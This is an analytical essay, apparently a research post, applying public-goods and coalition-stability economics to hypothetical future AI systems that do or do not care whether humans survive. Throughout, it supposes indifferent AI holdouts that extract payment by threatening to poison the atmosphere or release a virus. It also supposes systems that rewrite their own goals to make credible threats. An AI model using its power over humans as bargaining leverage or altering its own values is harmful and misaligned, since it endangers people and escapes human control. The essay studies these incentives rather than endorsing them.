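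Suppose instead that each of the hundred systems is equally likely to have a stake of 4 or 0, independently of the others. About fifty will have a stake of 4, for a total of about 200, which is about twice the 98 units that protection requires. Each system reports its stake and can refuse any deal that would leave it worse off on average.

The group cannot charge a system that reports a stake of 0, so a system that cares can avoid payment by reporting 0. It will admit its stake only if doing so makes protection sufficiently more likely. If admitting it raises the probability of protection by d, the system will pay at most 4d on average.

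That probability d is the chance that the system is pivotal, because its report matters only when the others' reports leave the group exactly one short of the number needed to go ahead. Even if the group goes ahead when at least half the systems report a stake, which makes d about as large as possible, d is only 8 percent. A caring system would then pay at most about 0.32 units on average, and fifty of them would pay at most about 16 in total. The rule leads to protection about half the time, so its average cost is about 53 units, more than three times what the group can collect.

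If the group goes ahead only when unusually many systems report a stake, it can demand more from them, since a pivotal system will contribute up to its full 4 units. With a hundred systems, the group can cover its costs by requiring at least 61 to report a stake. But the chance that so many systems care is below 2 percent. The best voluntary procedure therefore protects humans in about one case in fifty, even though protection is worthwhile whenever at least 25 systems care, which is almost certain.

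With 10,000 systems, d is at most 0.8 percent, and with a million it is at most 0.08 percent. If the cost of protection grows in proportion to the number of systems, each caring system still has to pay as much as before, but its reason to be honest shrinks towards zero.

Lehrer and Neeman let people block a change that would harm them, but set aside the possibility that someone might reject a beneficial deal to get a better one. So these models include no holdouts in the strict sense, and real holdouts would add to the problem.

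### Whether the cost grows with the number of systems

*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) points out that early work, including Mailath and Postlewaite, assumed that the common project's cost grows in proportion to the number of parties. If the cost stays fixed, the conclusion can reverse.

The table below continues the example in which, on average, half the systems care. It shows the highest probability of protection that any voluntary procedure can achieve while collecting enough, on average, to cover the cost.

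| Number of systems | Protection always takes 98 units | Protection takes 0.98 units per system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 51% | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 87% | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | about 0 |

When the number of systems grows a hundredfold, each is about a tenth as likely to be pivotal, so each caring system will pay about a tenth as much. Since there are a hundred times as many caring systems, together they will pay about ten times as much. That is enough if the cost stays the same, but far too little if the cost also grows a hundredfold.

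The pattern matches a general result in Hellwig's *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (2003). He studied a good from which nobody can be excluded and whose costs and benefits do not depend on the number of participants. As that number grows, voluntary provision approaches the efficient level, provided that level has an upper limit. In an earlier working paper, *The Impact of the Number of Participants*, he concluded that extra participants always help under these conditions.

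In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, a group succeeds only if enough of its members are active. Without an organization, a very large group almost certainly succeeds if the number required grows more slowly than the two-thirds power of the group's size, and fails if it grows faster. For a group of a million, the two-thirds power is 10,000. A fixed requirement of 25 contributors easily meets the condition for success, but a requirement that every system contribute does not. However, members' costs in the model vary and can be close to zero, so a larger group contains more people who find it easy to help. A larger group of identical AI systems would not have that advantage.

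Keeping humans alive seems to take a roughly fixed amount of resources. Eight billion people need the same amount of food, air and energy whether ten AI systems exist or ten million, and the same amount of sunlight must reach Earth however many systems own the collectors. Monitoring grows with the number of systems, because each additional one that could poison the atmosphere has to be watched.

Total compensation may also grow with the number of systems. Suppose each system whose restraint is necessary loses between 0 and 1 unit by holding back, and only that system knows how much. Every system can then claim to lose 1. Paying each of them that amount would take 9 units for nine systems, but with 302 systems it would use up the coalition's whole surplus of 302. Mailath and Postlewaite's result is therefore a greater threat to agreements in which many systems must give something up than to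 a fund for food and shelter.

### Oil fields

American oil fields show how long an agreement can take even when the parties broadly accept that it would be efficient. An oil field often lies under land with several owners, and "unitization" means running the whole field as one operation. Lehrer and Neeman cite research by the economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins on how slowly this happened. Drillers first found petroleum in the United States in 1859, but as late as 1975, up to 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent of those in Texas were not fully unitized.

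Lehrer and Neeman give this as their most striking example of how the number of parties and uncertainty about costs and benefits can slow reform. The figures do not show how much of the delay came from owners who wanted better terms and how much from honest disagreement about what each share was worth. AI systems might estimate an oil field's value far more accurately than twentieth-century landowners could. Better estimates would reduce the disagreement, but an owner who knew exactly what his consent was worth could still hold out for better terms.

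### Votes that bind everyone

Majority rule takes away each party's veto. *Bargaining collectively* (Bond and Eraslan, 2005) studies negotiations between one party and a group whose vote binds all its members. For example, when a troubled company renegotiates its debt, its bondholders may vote on an offer that treats them all equally. A bondholder who votes against the offer cannot demand a better price for himself.

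If all 109 AI systems decided by majority vote, the hundred caring systems could require the nine to hold back without paying them anything. The nine would reject majority rule if they knew they could collect 30.2 units each without it. They might accept it before anyone knew which systems could hold out on which questions. A system that expects to face many holdouts over the years and to be one only occasionally should prefer majority rule.

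A binding vote also makes honesty easier. If every system must contribute an equal share when the vote passes, however it voted, a caring system has no reason to hide its concern, because voting no does not reduce its share. *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that efficient provision is possible in a large economy because no individual alone can affect the total outcome. But in a voluntary deal, that same lack of influence makes hiding one's concern almost free of risk, and a party can lower its own payment by lying.

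The majority still has to enforce its decision, even against members who welcomed the procedure. Battaglini and Palfrey give the example of a community event that needs three of ten people to help. The event is worth 0.5 to each person, and the cost of helping varies between 0 and 1. Everyone would agree in advance to draw lots, since even the busiest person has an expected cost of only 0.3. But someone who is drawn and has a cost above 0.5 will not turn up unless the others can make him.

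When there is no enforcement, Battaglini and Palfrey recommend first asking who is willing to help. If enough people volunteer, the group draws the helpers from among them, and otherwise nobody does anything. In several laboratory experiments they cite, groups whose members could talk beforehand came up with similar arrangements. This works for paying the 98 units, where one contributor can replace another, but not for the nine holdouts, because a hundred volunteers cannot make up for one system that releases a virus.

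### Doing without the holdout

A coalition that cannot overrule a holdout may be able to replace it. If humans needed only eight of the nine systems to show restraint, the coalition could make the systems compete to be included. Any system that asked for 30 units would risk being left out, so competition should push the price towards zero unless the nine agreed not to undercut each other.

Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, show how to measure how much a substitute helps when values are private. Their theorem applies when the parties' values are independent and each party might turn out to have nothing to gain from a deal, as in Mailath and Postlewaite's setting. Under these conditions, a mediator who wants honest answers and an efficient outcome every time must let each party keep, on average, everything its participation adds.

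Suppose a deal would create an expected 302 units and needs the caring coalition and all nine holdouts. Each of the ten parties adds 302, because without it the others get nothing. The mediator must therefore pay out 3,020 units but has only 302, so an outsider would have to supply the other 2,718. If any single holdout were replaceable at no extra cost, each of the nine would add nothing, and the mediator would need no subsidy. If going ahead without one of them cost an extra 12 units, the subsidy would be nine times 12, or 108. Segal and Whinston describe this as reducing the "hold-out power" of individual agents, and recommend choosing property rights that let the others achieve more without any one member.

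For AI systems, a substitute could be a shelter, a defence or another source of energy. If the coalition could protect humans against any one holdout for 5 units, no holdout could demand more than 5. Nine payments of 5 would total 45 units and leave each caring system with 2.57, compared with 0.302 without a substitute. Research on shelters and defences could therefore be worthwhile even if the coalition never used them, because it would lower what holdouts could demand.

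Setting the price in advance could have a similar effect. Lawyers distinguish a property rule, under which an owner can refuse any offer, from a liability rule, under which others may override his rights if they pay for the damage. In Segal and Whinston's two-party case, the best liability rule sets the payment at the affected party's average loss and requires a smaller subsidy than the best simple property right. A liability rule for human safety would let the coalition require a system to hold back in return for a fixed payment. Nine indifferent systems lose nothing by holding back, so a fair payment would be close to zero. Someone would have to enforce this rule, as with majority rule.

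Segal and Whinston find that, when no outsider subsidizes the bargaining, a price set close to either extreme can produce a worse result than giving one party outright ownership. Holdouts would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses while the AI systems negotiated the price.

### Deadlines

A deadline stops holdouts from waiting for a better offer, but the result depends on who makes the final offer. If the coalition can make each holdout a final offer of 1 unit, an indifferent system is better off accepting. The nine payments would leave the caring systems with 293 units in total.

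The deadline could instead help the holdouts. Suppose each of the nine names a final price without knowing what the others will ask. If all ask for 33 units, the total is 297 and the coalition can just afford it. If all ask for 34, the total is 306 and the deal fails. A rule allowing another round would save the deal, but holdouts who expected one would have less reason to ask for less in the first round.

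Some deadlines come from events. If humans would die before the talks ended, the caring systems would lose 302 units, while the indifferent ones would lose only the payments they had hoped for. A deadline that the coalition sets itself works only if the coalition would walk away, and the holdouts may doubt that it would give up those 302 units to punish nine systems.

### Verifying one another's values

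If AI systems could verify one another's values, a caring system could no longer pass as indifferent. The hundred systems could then charge each member according to its true stake, and having many parties would no longer undermine honesty.

They might not have to force anyone to submit to inspection. A truly indifferent system would have reason to prove its indifference, because imitators could reduce its payment from 30.2 units to 0.02. Once the indifferent systems had done so, any system that refused inspection would look like a caring one pretending to be indifferent. This approach requires a reliable test of values and fails if a system can change its values before the inspection.

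Verification would not weaken the nine real holdouts. Their power comes from what they can do to humans, and proof of their indifference would make their refusal more believable. If they could inspect the caring systems too, they would also know exactly the most the coalition could give them.

Similar origins might partly replace direct inspection when inspection is impossible. Lehrer and Neeman allow neighbours to have related values but assume that you can learn almost nothing about the whole group from one person's value. They give a simple counterexample in which either everyone gains from a change or everyone loses. The group can then ask everybody, go ahead only if all report a gain, and use fines to deter anyone from lying alone. Earlier economists had shown that even slight correlation between people's values could make almost any decision rule workable. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that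 this would help large human groups, because an organizer would have to know how each person's beliefs relate to those of particular others.

AI systems trained from the same model could be closer to the counterexample. If ninety copies report that they care about humans and ten claim to be indifferent, the ten will look suspicious. But a fine for disagreeing with the majority would also punish a copy whose values had really changed, and would do nothing about nine indifferent systems from a different developer.

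## Whether a coalition lasts when members can leave

A coalition that has dealt with its holdouts and begun to protect humans can still break up, because a member might do better by leaving while the others carry on the work. Countries face the same problem with climate treaties. Any country can refuse to sign or can withdraw later, and no court can make it comply. Economists therefore ask which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

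A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining, allowing in both cases for how the others would respond. These conditions come from research on cartels. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, trace them to a 1983 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. A firm that leaves a cartel can sell as much as it likes while the remaining members keep the price up, though they may keep it up less once the firm has gone.

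The coalition of 25 systems in the earlier example meets both conditions. A coalition of 26 is not internally stable, because any member could leave and the rest would still protect humans.

### Three countries out of ten

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study treaties on shared resources. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of the first model with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to each of the ten. Cutting q units costs a country q²/8, so each further unit costs more than the last.

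A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because the next unit would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Coalition members also count one another's benefits, so they cut more as the coalition grows.

| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
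| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 320 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The largest stable coalition has three members. Each gets 4,600 and would get the same by leaving. In a coalition of four, each member gets 5,600 but could get 6,200 outside. A member that left would save 3,000 in costs but lose 2,400 in benefits because total cuts would fall. The coalition of three achieves about 12 percent of what full cooperation would add. Changing the benefit or cost of a unit would not make a larger coalition stable, because the savings and losses from leaving would change in the same proportion.

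Barrett's second model lets the countries meet repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat. In theory, any number of patient countries could sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop all cuts for ever after a single breach. But after a breach they would all prefer to forget the threat and start again, and a potential cheat knows this. Barrett therefore allowed only "renegotiation-proof" punishments, which the other countries would not want to negotiate away.

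In one numerical example in the FAO text, at most 67 countries can sustain full cooperation. If cutting pollution becomes about a third cheaper, the limit rises to 102, but the gain from cooperating falls by more than half. This is because countries then make more of the cuts without a treaty.

The FAO text also discusses a fund through which rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve wildlife, which is a little like a coalition that has to pay holdouts. When the cost of conservation falls a thousandfold, the number of donors who can sustain full cooperation rises from 3 to 71, but the amount twenty donors could gain by cooperating falls from about 1,823 to 0.02. Large treaties are stable mainly where they achieve little, a pattern economists call the "paradox of international agreements."

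### A contribution that costs 1

In a simpler version, each country either contributes or does not. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can then sustain full cooperation, and that how small depends on the costs and benefits. In both this paper and the published version, Barrett (1999), the limit ranges from fewer than three countries for some problems to at least 200 for others.

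Suppose each of the hundred AI systems can make one contribution to human welfare. A contribution costs the contributor 1 unit and is worth b to every system, including the contributor. If b is below 1, no system contributes alone. The stable coalition is the smallest one whose members together value a contribution at more than it costs, as in the four-player example that Okada recounts.

| Worth of a contribution to each system (b) | Stable coalition | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider | Net gain of each if all 100 contribute |
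|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 39 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 14 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 0.011 | 91 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.1 |

Humans receive 3 contributions when the systems care most about them, and 91 when the systems care 36 times less. In the first case each contribution is worth 0.4, so three members are enough to make contributing worthwhile and the other 97 can stay out. In the second it is worth only 0.011, so almost all the systems have to take part, and each member knows that the deal fails if it leaves.

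The coalition of 91 is fragile, however, because each member nets only 0.001. An attendance cost of 0.002 would keep all of them away. Costs due after signing could draw in a few more members, but they could never exceed 0.1 per member, since each nets at most that much even in a full coalition. Systems with stronger concern would net 39 each under full cooperation and could bear almost any organizing cost, but they cannot hold together a coalition of more than three. Barrett likewise concluded that countries are least able to sustain cooperation when they need it most.

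This dilemma applies to goods that come in degrees, such as how much land or energy humans receive. When protection is all or nothing, free riders don't leave humans worse off. So if AI systems care only slightly about humans, humans might be fairly safe from extinction but still get only a small part of the good life that the systems would jointly choose to give them.

The dilemma also depends on the assumption that only one coalition can form. At b = 0.4, another three systems could sign a separate agreement. Each would gain 1.2 from the three new contributions and give up 1, whatever the first three were doing. More groups of three could do the same, until 33 coalitions had formed and 99 systems were contributing. At b = 0.15, fourteen coalitions of seven would bring in 98. Geir Asheim and colleagues showed in 2006 that two climate agreements can likewise leave every country better off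 than a single global one. So strong concern can still lead to a lot of help, provided that each extra contribution is worth as much as the last and each small coalition can cover its organizing costs. Allowing several agreements helps less when concern is slight. At b = 0.03, two coalitions of 34 can form, but the remaining 32 systems are too few for a third.

### Punishments that hurt the punishers

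If the systems are asked to contribute in every round and one defects, the others could respond by withholding their own contributions. Barrett considered a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a party that has skipped a contribution must then contribute while the others skip theirs.

With three systems and b = 0.4, each nets 0.2 in a normal round. While a defector makes up for its lapse, the other two contribute nothing and each get 0.4 from its contribution, so they gain by punishing it. With four systems, each nets 0.6 in a normal round, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by punishing. The others would forgive a defector at once, so a system could skip its contribution without being punished. With a hundred systems, each punisher would give up a normal round worth 39 to get 0.4.

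The limit in this case is 1 + 1/b, which allows at most 3 systems at b = 0.4 and 91 at b = 0.011. Barrett proved that no gentler punishment, such as having only some of the others stop, does better in his model.

Other researchers dispute how far this result extends. The paper *how to cooperate in the emissions game* proposes a strategy that responds to a shortfall in proportion to its size and restores full cooperation soon afterwards. It proves that, under certain conditions, no player or group gains by deviating from this strategy or can persuade the others to renegotiate it. In Barrett's game, by contrast, a country contributes everything or nothing, which leaves little room for a proportional response. A laboratory experiment, *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), tested two of Barrett's predictions, including that the number of cooperating parties does not depend on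 group size, and found very limited support for them.

Barrett also considered the case where members always keep their promises. In the linear case with a fixed cost of contributing, the limit on full cooperation was the same. The most a member can do to harm the others is stop contributing, which it would also do if it left. A treaty that deters members from leaving therefore also deters them from cheating, but ensuring that members keep their promises does not make anyone join.

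The treaty bots and deposits that optimists propose could make sure that members pay what they owe, but they would not give outsiders a reason to join.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how a coalition can last even when members can leave. Nearly every country belongs to it. Barrett attributes this to the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, and points out that industrial countries would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if nobody else did. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to deter free riders.

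### How the result depends on costs

Barrett's results vary with the formulas used for costs and benefits. Across four formulas in the FAO text, a stable treaty can have no members, two, three, or any number up to full membership. In the last case, the number depends on the values chosen.

Karp and Simon argue that economists have been too pessimistic because they relied on a few convenient formulas. They prove that a stable coalition never exceeds three members if every unit of cuts is worth the same, each country would begin cutting on its own, and the cost of a further unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. Economists' earlier formulas all used costs that rise this way. But a country may switch from one technology to another as it cuts more, and the cost of further units can then level off after a steep rise. With such costs, a stable coalition can be as large as you like, even if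 the gains from cooperation are also large.

For example, suppose a unit of help for humans is worth 1 to each of the hundred systems, and each can provide one unit at a cost of 2.5. This is the b = 0.4 case on a different scale, and a coalition of three is stable. Now suppose a new technology lets each system provide up to four more units at a cost of 89.5 per unit. Only a coalition of at least 90 would use it.

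A member of such a coalition receives 450 units of help, worth 1 each to it, and pays 360.5, so it nets 89.5. If it left, the remaining 89 members would abandon the expensive technology and provide only 89 units between them. The leaver would get those for free, but it would still be slightly worse off, so it stays. Outsiders don't join because they already get 450 units for free. The coalition of 90 is therefore stable, and its members each net 179 times as much as members of a coalition of three.

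A costly option that nobody would use alone can thus hold a large coalition together, because the others would drop the option if one member left. This isn't guaranteed, because the coalition of three is still stable, and the outcome depends on which coalition the systems expect. A member of the larger coalition would also lose only half a unit by leaving.

Economists have also questioned the simulations in which Barrett found stable treaties of any size. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis found in 2006 that a stable treaty in that type of model can have at most four members as long as no country reaches a limit on its emissions. Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph found larger coalitions when such limits bind, as when a country has already cut its emissions to zero. For AI systems, the equivalent limit might be the most that each can contribute. A coalition that already asks its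 members for everything they can give cannot demand more as it grows, which removes one reason to leave.

### Members who foresee further exits

The usual stability test assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay. A member that looks further ahead might expect more departures.

In the FAO example, a member of a coalition of five gets 7,000 and would get 8,600 as an outsider to a coalition of four. But another member would then leave, and the first leaver would end up outside a coalition of three with 6,200. A member that foresees this stays, so the coalition of five is stable. The same reasoning rules out coalitions of six and seven but allows eight. A member of the eight gets 13,600. If it left, others would follow until five members remained, and it would get 11,800. Foresight therefore raises the total payoff from 57,200 to 161,200, out of a possible 200,000.

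Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra (2001) studied parties that can sign binding agreements, form several coalitions and predict how the others will regroup if one leaves. With costs like those in the FAO example, everyone stays in one coalition if the group has 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 members. A group of 12 breaks up because a party that left would expect the other 11 to form coalitions of 8 and 3, and would gain slightly more from their efforts than from staying.

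For the hundred AI systems, the sequence continues with 31, 48 and 74. Since 100 is not in it, the systems would split into coalitions of 74, 20 and 5, leaving one system on its own. Together they would give humans 59 percent of what a full coalition would give. If the only coalition had three members, humans would get about 1 percent.

This is much better than Barrett's result, but even binding contracts and perfect foresight don't produce full cooperation. The outcome is also sensitive to small changes in the number of systems. Seventy-four would stay together, but 73 would split into groups of 48, 20 and 5 and give humans half as much. The lone system does best, so every system has an incentive to be that one.

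Whether a coalition lasts depends largely on whether a system that leaves can come back. In Ray and Vohra's model, parties commit themselves to the coalitions they form. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, instead assume that parties who sign nothing today can negotiate again tomorrow, but that a long-term contract is permanent once signed.

Suppose all hundred systems are expected to sign, with b = 0.4, and one leaves. The other 99 can sign without it and net 38.6 each in every round, or they can wait one round, get nothing, and net 39 each in every later round once the missing system returns. By waiting, each gives up 38.6 now and gains 0.4 in every later round, which makes up for the loss after about 97 rounds. If the systems are patient enough to wait, leaving only delays the agreement, and the system that left loses a round of benefits. It therefore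 has no reason to leave, and the full coalition is stable. With slight concern, at b = 0.011, the gains from waiting make up for the loss after about eight rounds.

The 99 will wait only if they expect the missing system to come back. If it could commit to staying out, they would do better to sign at once. Okada differed from Ellingsen and Paltseva on this same point, whether a party can refuse for good or can only postpone its answer. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that small changes in how their model and related ones treat short-term contracts can decide whether large coalitions are stable.

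### Asking less of each member

A coalition might also attract more members by asking less of them. In Barrett's models, members value one another's benefits as highly as their own. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022) let a treaty set a lower weight. They liken the Kyoto Protocol to a treaty with a weight close to one, and the Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own targets, to a treaty with a much lower weight. They find that treaties with a low weight attract more members, demand less of each, end sooner and produce greater welfare overall.

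If members of the hundred systems' coalition give one another's benefits a lower weight, that can help, because more of them must then take part before any will contribute, and so more of them are pivotal. At b = 0.4 and full weight, three members are enough to make contributing worthwhile. At a weight of 11 percent, it takes 15 members, and each nets 5. At 1.6 percent, it takes 95, and each nets 37.

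However, the members must be unable to change the weight. Suppose one of the 95 leaves. Under the treaty, the other 94 should stop contributing, but they would each net 36.6 by raising the weight slightly and continuing to contribute. A system that expected this would leave. Colombo and colleagues take the weight as given, whereas Barrett would let the members renegotiate it.

In their model, a coalition also grows over time if the world its members care about has a fixed end date. The linear example suggests why. As the end approaches, a contribution has less time to do good, so b falls and more members are needed to make it worthwhile. A coalition could grow from 3 systems to 91 as b fell from 0.4 to 0.011. Once b dropped below 0.01, even a hundred members would not be enough, and the coalition would dissolve. So a coalition can grow without its members becoming more committed. With no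 end date, the coalition stays the same size. Colombo and colleagues note that Rubio and Ulph found the opposite in a model where pollution accumulates, with treaties losing members as the damage builds up.

### Coalitions of people

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups of four people decide whether to form an organization that required its members to contribute to a common fund. Each group played together for 20 rounds. At the start of each round, each player received 20 points and said whether they were willing to take part. Those who were willing then voted, and the organization formed only if all of them accepted. Members had to contribute all their points, while everyone else could contribute as little as they liked.

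In one version, each point in the fund gave every player 0.4 points. An organization of three then left its members with about 23.3 points each and an outsider with up to 44. Everybody kept 20 if there was no organization and nobody contributed, so players who cared only about points should have formed organizations of three. In the other version, each point in the fund gave every player 0.65 points, and two members should have been enough.

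The players behaved differently. They formed an organization in 43 percent of rounds in the first version and 60 percent in the second, and by the final rounds 70 to 100 percent of groups had one. About three quarters of these organizations included everyone, because players were reluctant to let anyone free-ride.

Kosfeld and colleagues explain this reluctance by a dislike of unequal payoffs. A member of an organization of three gets 3.3 points more than he would with no organization, but the outsider gets 20.7 points more than he does, so he doesn't have to dislike inequality very much to refuse. Once the others expect him to refuse, nobody can free ride by staying out, and joining becomes each player's best choice. With the higher return, each member of an organization of three gets 38.3 points. He would give up much more by refusing, so he would refuse only if he disliked inequality far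 more.

Karp and Simon list this experiment, along with two others from 2009 by Burger and Kolstad and by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, as moderate support for the prediction that few parties will take part in the simplest version of the game. The results of Kosfeld and colleagues only partly fit that prediction. Their groups often failed to organize, but those that succeeded usually included everybody. A group of four is also an easy test, since three members can readily see who the fourth is and what he gains. The experiment offers little evidence about whether 99 AI systems would give up 38.6 units each because one system had stayed out.

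### Speed and self-binding among AI systems

AI systems could notice a departure and respond to it much faster than governments can, but this would not remove Barrett's limits. Responding very fast is equivalent to parties caring about the future almost as much as the present, and his limits hold even then. In his models, large groups fail to punish a departure because punishing hurts them, and they would still be unwilling if they could do it in a second.

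Speed helps more when the others respond by waiting. If a round of talks took a day, the 99 systems would make up what they lost by waiting in a little over three months, which is a short time for systems that expect to last thousands of years. But nobody contributes during the wait, and humans might not survive even a short wait.

Being able to make binding commitments could matter more. Barrett accepts that full cooperation would be possible if members could commit to stop contributing whenever one of them left. Governments cannot credibly commit to this because they can always reopen a treaty. AI systems might be able to, either by handing the decision to a machine that they had all inspected and could no longer alter, or by changing their own goals so that they would want to stop contributing when a member left.

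Carrying out this kind of threat would harm humans first. If the machine wrongly concluded that a member had left, or if one system left despite the threat, the other 99 would abandon people they would rather help.

Systems that can commit to joining a coalition can also commit to staying out. At b = 0.4, if one system irrevocably refused to join before the others had committed, the others could go ahead without it and get 38.6 each, or get nothing. They would probably go ahead, and the system that refused would get 39.6 without contributing. Every system has this incentive, so each would want to be the first to refuse irrevocably. If three or fewer systems were still free to join by the time anyone proposed a coalition, humans would get at most three contributions.

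## Whether conditional contracts can stop free-riding

A system that stays out of a coalition is counting on the others to go ahead without it. The others could deter this by agreeing beforehand not to go ahead without it. One way is an assurance contract, a pledge to pay that binds only if enough others pledge too.

### Two reasons not to build a dike

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If a resident shows up to build it and the others don't, his effort is wasted and his payoff is −100, compared with 0 for staying home. If the others do build it, he gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. He does better at home in both cases, in the first because he lacks assurance that anyone else will come, and in the second because he can free-ride.

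Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people gather at the town hall. Nobody can then waste his effort, so the −100 becomes 0, but a resident can still hope to get the 950 by staying home while others build the dike. If the mayor says that work will start only if everybody comes, a resident can no longer get the 950, because the town has no dike unless he helps.

A unanimous contract would work the same way for the hundred AI systems. Each pledges 0.98 units, and the pledges bind only if all hundred sign. If the others sign, a system gains 3.02 by signing and nothing by refusing. In Dixit and Olson's game, 25 attendees would go ahead for a gain of 0.08 each, so an attendance cost of 0.1 kept everyone away. Here 99 signatories would not go ahead, so each system would lose 3.02 by staying away and could bear an attendance cost of almost that much.

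Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, though. Tabarrok points out that if agreeing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, residents who expect the others to stay at home will stay at home too.

The contract also fails if a single party refuses, either because it is irrational or because the designer misjudged what it wanted. If each system fails to sign 1 percent of the time, all the systems in a group of a hundred will sign 37 percent of the time, and all those in a group of a thousand only about once in 23,000 attempts.

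### A thousand agents and a 90 percent threshold

With a lower threshold, the contract can take effect even if some agents refuse to sign. Forethought models this with N agents who decide simultaneously whether to sign. If at least a fraction q of them sign, each signatory pays $1, and qN dollars go to a shared good. If fewer sign, nobody pays. Each agent values a dollar of the shared good at m times a dollar of its own projects. If the contract takes effect, it is worth mqN to an agent that didn't sign and mqN − 1 to one that did.

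Suppose there are 1,000 agents, a threshold of 90 percent and a weight m of 1 percent. Success is worth $9 to each agent, or $8 after paying $1. All 1,000 signing is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could drop out and keep its dollar. Forethought therefore looks for a mixed equilibrium, in which every agent signs with the same probability.

Signing gains an agent $8 if exactly 899 of the other 999 sign, because the contract then needs its signature. Signing loses the agent $1 if 900 or more of the others sign. With fewer than 899, it makes no difference. An agent is willing to choose at random only if the possible gain and loss balance:

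8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(900 or more others sign)

If X is the number of others who sign, the general condition is (mqN − 1) × Pr(X = qN − 1) = Pr(X ≥ qN). In the example, it holds when each agent signs with about 89.5 percent probability. The chance that exactly 899 others sign is then about 3.7 percent, and the chance that at least 900 do is about 30 percent. The contract succeeds only about 33 percent of the time, although success would return nine dollars for every dollar paid.

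The hundred AI systems would do somewhat better. With a threshold of 90, each signatory contributes 1.09 units for something worth 4, and the same method gives a success rate of about 45 percent.

### A hundred million agents

Forethought also finds that if each of 100 million agents puts a weight of 0.1 percent on the shared good, success is worth $90,000 to each agent and the contract goes through 99 percent of the time. The normal approximation to the binomial distribution confirms the 99 percent figure.

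For a weight of 0.001 percent, where success is worth $900, Forethought reports a success rate of 0.001 percent, which appears to be an error. The number of signatories has a standard deviation of about 3,000, and the equilibrium condition puts its average about 3.06 standard deviations below the threshold. The chance of reaching the threshold is therefore about 0.1 percent, a hundred times the reported figure. Even at the corrected rate, the contract would almost always fail.

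The same approximation shows how large the gains must be for the contract to have an even chance.

| Number of agents | Benefit per dollar paid that gives a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 | $4 |
| 1,000 | $12 |
| 10,000 | $38 |
| 1 million | $376 |
| 100 million | $3,760 |

The necessary benefit per unit contributed grows with the square root of the number of agents, because each is less likely to be pivotal in a larger group. Whether a larger group of AI systems does better therefore depends on what else grows. If a million systems each had a stake of 4 and protection still took 98 units, each signatory would contribute about a ten-thousandth of a unit, and the contract would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. If a thousand systems shared the original total stake of 400, the benefit per unit contributed would stay at 3.67, and the success rate would fall from 45 percent to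 well under 1 percent.

### Drawing lots for the signatories

These rates assume that each agent randomizes independently. Forethought's discussion leaves out an equilibrium in which the agents share a single random draw. The calculations here are new but use the same payoffs.

Suppose a public lottery names exactly 900 of the 1,000 agents. Each named agent expects the other 899 to sign and the remaining 100 not to. Its signature decides the outcome, so it signs and gains $8 instead of nothing. An unnamed agent would pay $1 to sign and get no added benefit, so it stays out and gains $9. No agent would gain by changing its choice, and the contract always succeeds if nobody errs.

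But errors are again a problem. If each of the 900 named agents has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to sign, all of them sign only about 41 percent of the time.

Naming a few spare agents makes the contract much more likely to succeed. If the lottery names 902 agents, the contract can tolerate two failures and succeeds about 94 percent of the time. Each named agent still prefers to sign, because an $8 gain outweighs a $1 loss even when the gain is less likely. With 903 named, each agent's chance of being pivotal becomes too small, and they would no longer all sign. At an error rate of 1 percent, the lottery could name up to 911 agents and succeed about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 0.01 percent if it named only 900.

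So a 90 percent contract has a much better chance than independent coin tosses suggest, provided that the agents can agree on a list of participants and a source of randomness that none of them controls. The result must also be final. If the organizers replaced any named agent that refused, each named agent would get $9 by refusing and only $8 by joining, so all of them would want to refuse.

### Paying signatories when the contract fails

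Tabarrok's proposal, the dominant assurance contract, addresses the fear that others won't sign. The organizer promises that if too few people sign, those who did will receive a bonus. If enough people sign, the signatories pay and the organizer provides the good.

Suppose an organizer offers this contract to the hundred systems with a threshold of 100, a payment of 0.98 and a bonus of 0.2, and signing involves an attendance cost of 0.1. A system that refuses nets nothing. A system that signs nets 2.92 if the other 99 also sign, and 0.1 if some of them don't. Signing is therefore dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the others do. Nobody signing is no longer an equilibrium, and the attendance cost no longer matters as long as the bonus exceeds it.

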